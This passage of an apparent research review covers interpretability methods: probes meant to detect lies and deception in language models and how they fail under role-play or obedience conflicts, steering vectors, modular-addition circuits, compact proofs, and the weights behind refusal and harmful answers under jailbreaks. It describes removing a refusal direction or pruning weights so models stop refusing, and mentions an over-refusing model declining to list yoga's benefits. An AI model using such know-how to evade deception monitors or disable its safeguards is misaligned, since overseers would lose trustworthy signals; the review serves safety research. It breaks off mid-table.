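Earlier truth probes had failed on a much simpler change, negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks, rather than linear classifiers, as probes in LLaMA-30B, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%.

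Because this is worse than guessing, the probes must have learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe that detected whether "earth" and "orbit the sun" belong together would do this because it would ignore the "doesn't". Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negations to help, and later researchers have included them, but other accidental correlations can remain.

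Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes in Llama-3.1-8B using Apollo's instruction pairs and 306 facts, and they base their conclusions on new data. A logistic regression probe that used only the last token had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out facts but 0.571 on two new datasets combined. The best of the five probes reached 0.722 on the combined datasets.

The best probe score was 0.992 on AI Liar, which has 54 examples, and 0.706 on the role-playing scenarios that Apollo had also used. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same question and answer and differ only in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The training pairs have the same structure. In the role-playing set, the prompt stays the same and the answer changes. The probes may therefore have learned mainly to detect the effect of a prompt.

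Bajwa and Poesio think Apollo's higher score on the role-playing set most plausibly comes from its larger model. Size may contribute, but a larger model does not solve the problem in general, because Apollo's instruction-pair probe in Llama-3.3-70B also fails on some data.

### Truth, role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies from three models. For each question, a model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character.

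In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second test, both replies followed the character's prompt. A further test set truth against following instructions by asking the model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and comparing "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

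| Training data for the probe | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
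| The same approach, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes all tended to rank a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that disobeyed them. Models usually obey instructions when they tell the truth, so the training data did little to train these probes to distinguish truth from obedience.

Hewitt and Liang's control task with random labels would not have revealed this confusion between truth and obedience. A probe for obedience would do as badly on random labels as a probe for truth, so both would pass. Detecting the confusion requires examples where truth and obedience conflict.

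Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe in the table by adding such examples to the training data. They told the model always to answer wrongly, supplied both a right and a wrong answer, and labelled each as true or false. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 with characters is more informative, although the true answer goes against the prompt there too. A probe that passes the tests for known confusions can still fail under other conditions. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

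The study counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model asked to play a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. A low score in the character tests is a clear failure for a truth probe, but not for a probe of the intent to deceive, because a model playing a part on request may not intend to deceive anyone.

### Deleting what a probe reads

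A probe that passes every transfer test may still detect information that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually check for this by deleting the probe's direction and measuring the change in performance. Unchanged performance is only weak evidence that the model ignores the information, and Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that a large drop in performance doesn't show that the model needed it.

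Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no answer $y$ in two coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first. Setting that coordinate to zero gives $(0, y)$. The old probe stops working, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The network's performance collapses if later layers use the first coordinate, even though $y is still present, and stays the same if they use only the second.

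Jiang looked for this in small networks, including transformers with about 830,000 parameters, on tasks such as counting how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, deleting the probe's direction reduced performance on the bracket task by close to a third, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations was still 100% accurate. On the parity task, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, deletion had little effect on performance, and a new probe again matched the original probe's accuracy.

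A stricter test is to fit a probe, delete its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then deleted all these directions in the running network and, for comparison, deleted the same number of random directions instead. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting the probe directions removed 78–98% of above-chance performance in nine of ten cases. Deleting random directions removed at most about 4%. The networks did depend on the information, although deleting one direction had suggested that they did not.

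One network trained on parity was an exception. Deleting 23 directions reduced linear probes to near chance but did not harm the network's performance, perhaps because it also stored the answer in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained models, the procedure reduced probes to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang did not study truth or deception, and information about them may not be as easy to erase.

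If deleting one direction causes a large drop in performance, and deleting random directions with similar variance does little damage, then the network relies on that direction. This result doesn't establish that the network would fail without the information the direction encodes.

### The best probe is rarely the best steering vector

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

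$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ records how much activations vary within each class. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is just the mean difference, which researchers have also used to find the activation direction linked to refusal. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class.

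For example, suppose the class averages differ by (3, 1) and the two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 9 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is (3/9, 1/1), or (1/3, 1). If the activations are normally distributed, this direction has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the mean difference. But the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, so a push along the better probe moves the activation only 60% as far along the mean difference as a push of the same length in the mean-difference direction.

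In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60–0.89. Directions nearer the mean difference were better for steering. Sadeghi and Becker made the comparison fair by adjusting each push so that it had the same effect on unrelated text. With this adjustment, the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, though some directions between the two steered better in the main experiment.

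This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The probes came from the formula above, not from logistic regression, so the percentages do not apply directly to Apollo's probe.

Bajwa and Poesio did use logistic regression, and found a similar split for deception. They asked the model whether a transcript was deceptive while steering its activations on that transcript. On familiar data, steering along the mean difference shifted the judgement by up to 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, while steering along the logistic direction shifted it by only 0.13 times that gap. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), a third kind of probe, which had learned which tokens to weight, steered better than either.

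Steering the model's judgement of deception had little effect on the model's own honesty. On the two new deception datasets, a second model rated the steered replies for deceptiveness on a ten-point scale, and the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points. Each rating averaged only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgements. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a mismatch between how well deception could be detected and how well it could be controlled.

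Steering can also succeed when researchers are wrong about what a direction represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the directions fixed and changed what the letters meant. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering still raised the old target letter's score by 3.00 relative to the alternative, while the score for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. On another dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. Truth directions built from multiple-choice answers also need to be tested with the letters' meanings changed.

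### What a probe adds to evidence from weights

A probe can be useful for monitoring without finding a cause, just as a barometer helps to forecast storms without causing them. But the relation between the probe's reading and the property must still hold in new conversations.

A probe can also show whether a property is present on a particular input, which weight evidence can't. The weights are the same when a model answers honestly and when it lies, so no analysis of the weights alone can show which replies are lies. Similarly, the weights of the two-unit network show that its second unit fires when $x_2$ exceeds 5, but only the activation on a particular input shows whether it has fired. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers are word for word the same, and the best probe still separated them almost perfectly. However, a low score on one input is no evidence about what the model would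 do on another.

Monitoring also needs to improve on simpler methods to be worth using. In one set of tests at Anthropic, just asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method also involved asking a model, in this case one fine-tuned for honesty, and reached 0.88.

### One signal or several

Whether one probe could catch all deception depends partly on whether all deception shares an internal signal. *Rift* (2026) provides the most optimistic evidence. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Other probes transferred between model families, and between role-play lies and a bluffing game. But checks on whether reply length explained the transfer between families gave mixed results, and all the lies came from prompts designed to produce them.

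Natarajan and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe's performance varied widely with the kind of deception tested. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on Apollo's instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on those questions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

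The best single probe raised the average only to 0.721, but choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. That choice was based on the test results, so part of the gain may be luck. Still, experiments on synthetic data suggested that knowing the type of deception in advance would often help. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Deception in those nine was therefore easy to separate from honesty in the activations, but this could be because each dataset had its own superficial cue that marked the deceptive examples.

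Some deception involves no false statement, as when a seller says that a car passed its last inspection but not that the inspection was six years ago. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive in this way. Even a perfect truth probe would miss this kind of deception, so a universal signal of deception would have to track something else, such as the intent to mislead.

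In its *Interpretability* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that a very advanced AI system would have to use to deceive anyone. Successful transfer can't establish that such mechanisms exist, because a signal may accompany every known lie without being needed for any of them. A better test would be to erase every linearly readable trace of the signal, as Jiang tried to do for parity, and see whether the model could still deceive people in situations that weren't used to find the signal.

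## Modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights

Some tasks are small enough for researchers to try to explain everything a network does, instead of looking for one signal inside it. The best-known example is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, so the answer is 7.

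The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run the network on all of them and check an explanation far more thoroughly than they could in a language model.

### A delayed jump in accuracy

The network had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

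The jump happened only with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, or another form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and performance on training and test pairs improved together.

### How the network adds

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The token vector for $a$ contains the cosine and sine of this angle. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the attention heads and the MLP combine them using the identities

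$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Both identities multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. Attention is well suited to this because a head multiplies values by proportions, and both vary with the input.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score, known as a logit. The output weights contain $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$, and combine them with the earlier results to give

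$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is at its maximum, 1.

At frequency 14, for example, 50 has the angle 70.1° and 70 has the angle 242.1°. Their sum is 312.2°, which is the angle of 7. The first identity gives 0.341 × (−0.468) − 0.940 × (−0.884) = 0.67, which is the cosine of 312.2°.

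With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. The network used five frequencies and added the results. The table shows the scores of four possible answers to 50 + 70. It counts all frequencies equally, although some count more than others in the real network.

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
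| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 104 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |
| 112 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 can hardly distinguish 7 from 112, but frequency 35 separates them easily.

### What came from weights, activations and ablation

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the matrix of token vectors. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were large, and the later parts of the network made significant use of 5 of these. The researchers also multiplied the matrices that lead from the neurons to the logits. The product was a sum of ten simple pieces, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

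These weights show which directions in the neurons' activations affect the output, but not whether the neurons compute the right values along them. To check this, the researchers recorded the activations for every possible pair of inputs. Along each of the ten directions, a single multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained 93–98% of the variance. The evidence for the middle of the algorithm is therefore a fit to activations. Such a fit would normally leave some doubt about untested inputs, but this one covered every possible input.

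Ablation confirmed that the network depended on these parts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neuron activations halved the loss, and removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, so the ten directions were both sufficient and necessary. The two reductions in loss were tiny in absolute terms, because the original loss was only 0.00000024.

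### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to study how the network changed during training. They computed a restricted loss with only these frequencies kept in the logits, and an excluded loss on the training pairs with only these frequencies removed. The excluded loss should be low if the network has memorised the pairs and high if it uses the general algorithm.

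For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. But the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means the general algorithm was gradually taking over. Test performance improved suddenly only after pass 9,400, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this delay to noise from the memorised solution interfering with the general one.

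Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could not generalise, which was true of its behaviour then but a poor forecast of what further training would do. However, the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have computed these two measures in advance. To avoid this problem, they suggest removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest loss. They still had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

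### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and found the same algorithm in each, but with different frequencies. One used frequencies 40, 44 and 53, none of which the first network used. The claim that the network adds by rotation therefore held for the new networks, but the claim that it uses frequency 14 did not.

A small difference in design can change the algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had normal attention and others constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. Both designs reached 100% accuracy. The networks with normal attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Those with constant attention used a different one, the Pizza.

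The Pizza algorithm also places the two numbers being added on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both give 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The pair 6 + 10 also gives 4, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily, and no multiplication.

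The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different sums. The formula for the logits shows this too:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor, which the Clock does not have, shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. A pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another, so when the factor is near zero at one frequency, other frequencies can compensate.

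Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the token vectors. With three circles, the Clock network still got everything right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every pair wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The two networks had the same accuracy before any circles were removed, and the token vectors formed circles in both, so neither a behavioural test nor an inspection of the token vectors would have predicted the difference.

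Zhong and colleagues also mixed normal and constant attention in varying proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, one-layer networks with circular token vectors switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But only 34% of the one-layer networks met the strict criterion for circular token vectors, and only 6–12% of networks with two to four layers did. Many of the others presumably used a different algorithm, but the researchers did not analyse them in detail.

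The distinction between Clock and Pizza is also not always clear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that in a network with constant attention, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. The neurons carried out the Pizza algorithm at their main frequency, but they also responded weakly at twice that frequency, which compensated for Pizza's failure when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle.

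*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Neurons with the same frequency give high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining several such sets leaves only one answer. In the table for 50 + 70, frequency 14 gives about equal scores to 7, 104 and 112, and the other frequencies rule out 104 and 112. This description applies to both kinds of network, but it is too general to predict that the Pizza network will fail at particular differences between the inputs when it loses a circle.

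An explanation can also fail to carry over to a slightly different task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of important frequencies was a good measure of progress for modular addition but not for modular multiplication, which needed a different measure.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Nanda and colleagues could confirm their network's accuracy by running it on all 12,769 inputs, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger tasks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore asked whether an explanation of the weights could guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs with less work than testing each one. They call such a guarantee a compact proof.

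The networks had one attention head and no MLP, and learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The head attends to a number about 3.4 times as much as to the number one below it, so it attends mostly to the largest. It then copies what it attends to into the output.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every sequence. Another proof takes less computation because it uses a mathematical property of attention and the fact that order hardly matters. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. If the network is right on the sequences made from 40, 25 and 12, and on those made from 40, 25 and 7, it must be right on the original. Many long sequences share the same simple cases, so there are far fewer cases to check.

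Proofs that need even less computation examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst about how the unexplained parts combine. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer 5 points ahead of any other. If the unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3, the network must be right. If it could change the lead by 6, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network answers correctly. A poor explanation therefore lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee, but can't make the guarantee false.

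The table gives averages over 151 networks.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check only the simple cases | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about separate parts | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also replace some matrices with simple approximations | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

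Checking the simple cases takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. For lists of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the proof from simple cases took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

An argument from the weights like this one can cover inputs nobody has tested. But a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 of the four-number sequences uncovered. A rare failure could be among them, so guaranteeing high average accuracy does not rule out a hidden trigger.

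### When the explanation is incomplete

The guarantee depends on how closely the explanation matches the weights. In the networks trained by Gross and colleagues, one simple pattern accounts for most of how the head distributes its attention. The guarantee tended to be higher in networks where this pattern was more dominant, even among proofs of the same type.

Small gaps in an explanation can compound quickly. If three factors in a product are each up to 10% too large, the product could be up to 33% too large, because 1.1³ = 1.331. Errors often partly cancel in practice, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

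Yip and colleagues extended the approach to the MLP in the Pizza networks. Earlier work had recorded what this MLP did on every input without explaining how the weights produced it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral,

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, at its own angle $\phi$. The angles are spread fairly evenly, so the rectangles add up to nearly the exact area. The actual error was 3–5%, while the upper limit that the researchers could prove without trying every input was 48–70%. The explanation gave a meaningful limit, but they could not prove how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

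Compact proofs can also expose gaps in an explanation that other tests miss. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was 0% for every network. They also repeated its proponents' interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so those interventions had been only weak evidence for the explanation.

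The proof based on the researchers' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and ran about three times faster than checking every input. For roughly half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these networks differed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, although all had learned the same task. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, however, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless includes compact proofs among the ways to grade explanations, because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well.

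### Obstacles to larger models

All the compact proofs described above are for networks with a single layer of attention, a single layer of neurons, or one of each. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method scales, and they expect worst-case errors to be a serious problem as networks get deeper. They suggest researchers might have to settle for estimates of the typical error instead of strict guarantees. Such estimates could be useful but would not cover every input.

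Finding the explanation is also slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer on one task, and their measures of progress apply only to that task. Automatically splitting a language model's weights into components might reduce the work, but a proof would still have to bound the effect of everything the components leave out.

The most basic obstacle may be that a proof needs an exact definition of success. For addition, the right answer to every input is known in advance. Nobody has a comparable definition of an honest or harmless reply, and even a complete account of a language model's weights would not provide one.

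## Harmful answers: a small set of weights shared across kinds of harm

Alignment training teaches chat models to help users but refuse harmful requests. A harmless reply has no exact definition, so studies of this behaviour score a model's replies to a sample of requests. These studies have located refusal mainly in activations. A 2026 study instead searched for the weights that produce harmful text when refusal fails.

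### One direction for refusal, or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

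Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Sufficient" here means that adding the direction causes a refusal while the rest of the model runs normally, not that the direction could produce one alone. The result also held for harmful requests from a dataset that wasn't used to find the direction. But in Llama 2 models, removing the direction had much less effect when the default system prompt came before the request.

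A single direction can control refusal even if the model has several mechanisms for it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different. Adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the vague or impossible requests, so removal was more selective than addition. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, other researchers have found infinitely many directions that can control refusal.

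Recognising harm also seems to be distinct from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the last token of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the request, cluster by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also cause refusals, but the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish them. A jailbreak may therefore prevent a refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

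### Weights that support refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected the roughly 3% of weights that ranked high only for refusals. Removing these weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from 0 to over 90%, with little loss on general tests.

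Freezing these weights during further training protected refusal only against small changes to the model. Fine-tuning could still undo the safety training, so refusal probably does not depend only on these weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. The weights were necessary for refusal in the original model, but locating them was not enough to preserve refusal after retraining.

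### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, adapted its method to the harmful answers themselves. They call their version Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). They also used it on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to much broader misbehaviour.

They started with 412 harmful requests and the answers given by a version of the model that no longer refused. They computed the signed weight attribution score of every weight on these answers and averaged it over the examples. A negative average means that the weight helps to produce the harmful answers. They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, but ignored the sign, because they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence on general abilities. They then set to zero the weights in

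$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p),$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights on harmful answers and $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ on ordinary ones. The symbol $\setminus$ means that weights in the second set are left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the candidates were the top 0.004% of weights on harmful answers, and the researchers spared any that were also in the top 0.07% on ordinary tasks. They chose these thresholds on another 100 harmful requests, looking for low harmfulness without much loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

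The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Pruning removed about 0.0005–0.001% of their parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is 80,000.

### Results on new requests

The test requests came from a second dataset and covered malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. A classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full compliance with specific, relevant information. Incoherent text therefore scored low even if the model had not refused. The researchers also used eight kinds of jailbreak to test what the models would do when refusal failed.

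The table gives average harmfulness before and after pruning in three of these tests.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in ten languages, with an added jailbreak instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Long prompts with 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| After further training on ordinary instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

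The result for other languages is some of the best evidence that the finding generalises. In Swahili, for example, pruning reduced Llama's score from 0.223 to 0.001. But the long prompts were an exception for Llama. With 16 examples of compliance instead of 256, the pruned model scored 0.245, slightly higher than the original's 0.218.

The hardest test combined two strong attacks, one of which disabled refusal. The pruned Llama model scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the original, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Many answers from the pruned models were repetitive or incoherent, but others were still harmful. Under the same attacks, pruning reduced scores by 92–97% in all three models on requests from the dataset used to find the weights, but it reduced Llama's score by only about half on the new requests. This gap suggests that part of the effect was specific to the original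 kind of request, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers selected the thresholds differently in the two experiments.

General abilities declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. The largest losses were in following instructions.

### From one kind of harm to another

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruned weights were separate sets for different kinds of harm, such as malware and hate speech. They found weights using one category of harm and tested the pruned model on another, after removing requests that belonged to both. For example, if the test category was privacy violations, they did not use requests for malware that steals personal data to find the malware weights.

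Pruning the weights found from one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. For instance, pruning weights found from malware also reduced harmful answers involving hate speech and adult content. The sets of weights for different categories overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with weights found from trivia questions.

The transfer between categories is more convincing than the low overlap with trivia, because it shows that removing the shared weights changes behaviour. The low overlap may be partly due to the method, which discards weights that matter for ordinary tasks before the comparison. Trivia answers are also short, whereas many harmful requests are for instructions or a piece of writing. A stricter control would use weights found from harmless requests for the same kinds of text.

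Alignment training teaches models to refuse requests in all of these categories. The experiments therefore don't show whether the shared weights support harmful answers in general or answers to the kinds of request the model has learned to refuse. Testing a kind of harm missing from the safety training would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Other sets of weights

As a control, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, with the same number in each matrix and nearly the same distribution of sizes as the targeted set. This left both harmfulness and general abilities essentially unchanged, so the effect depends on which weights they remove. But random pruning is a weak control, since most individual weights in a large model hardly matter.

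A more demanding control kept the highest-ranked weights and removed a similar number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the highest-ranked weights did, and the gap was wider under stronger attacks. In Llama, the control also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but the selected weights don't form a component with a sharp boundary, because the weights just below the threshold also contribute to harmful answers.

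The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so B-TAP does not automatically separate whatever behaviour it targets. But factual recall may be especially hard to isolate because many other tasks need it. Another narrow behaviour, such as writing recipes, might be as easy to separate as harmful answers are.

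### How the separation develops in training

OLMo 3 is an open model with saved versions from successive stages of training, so the researchers could see when harmful answers became separable from general abilities. At each stage, they looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. The second column comes from a jailbreak that left the model able to refuse, and the third from a test that also disabled refusal. They ran this harder test only on the chat versions.

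| OLMo 3 7B after | Reduction, refusal possible | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
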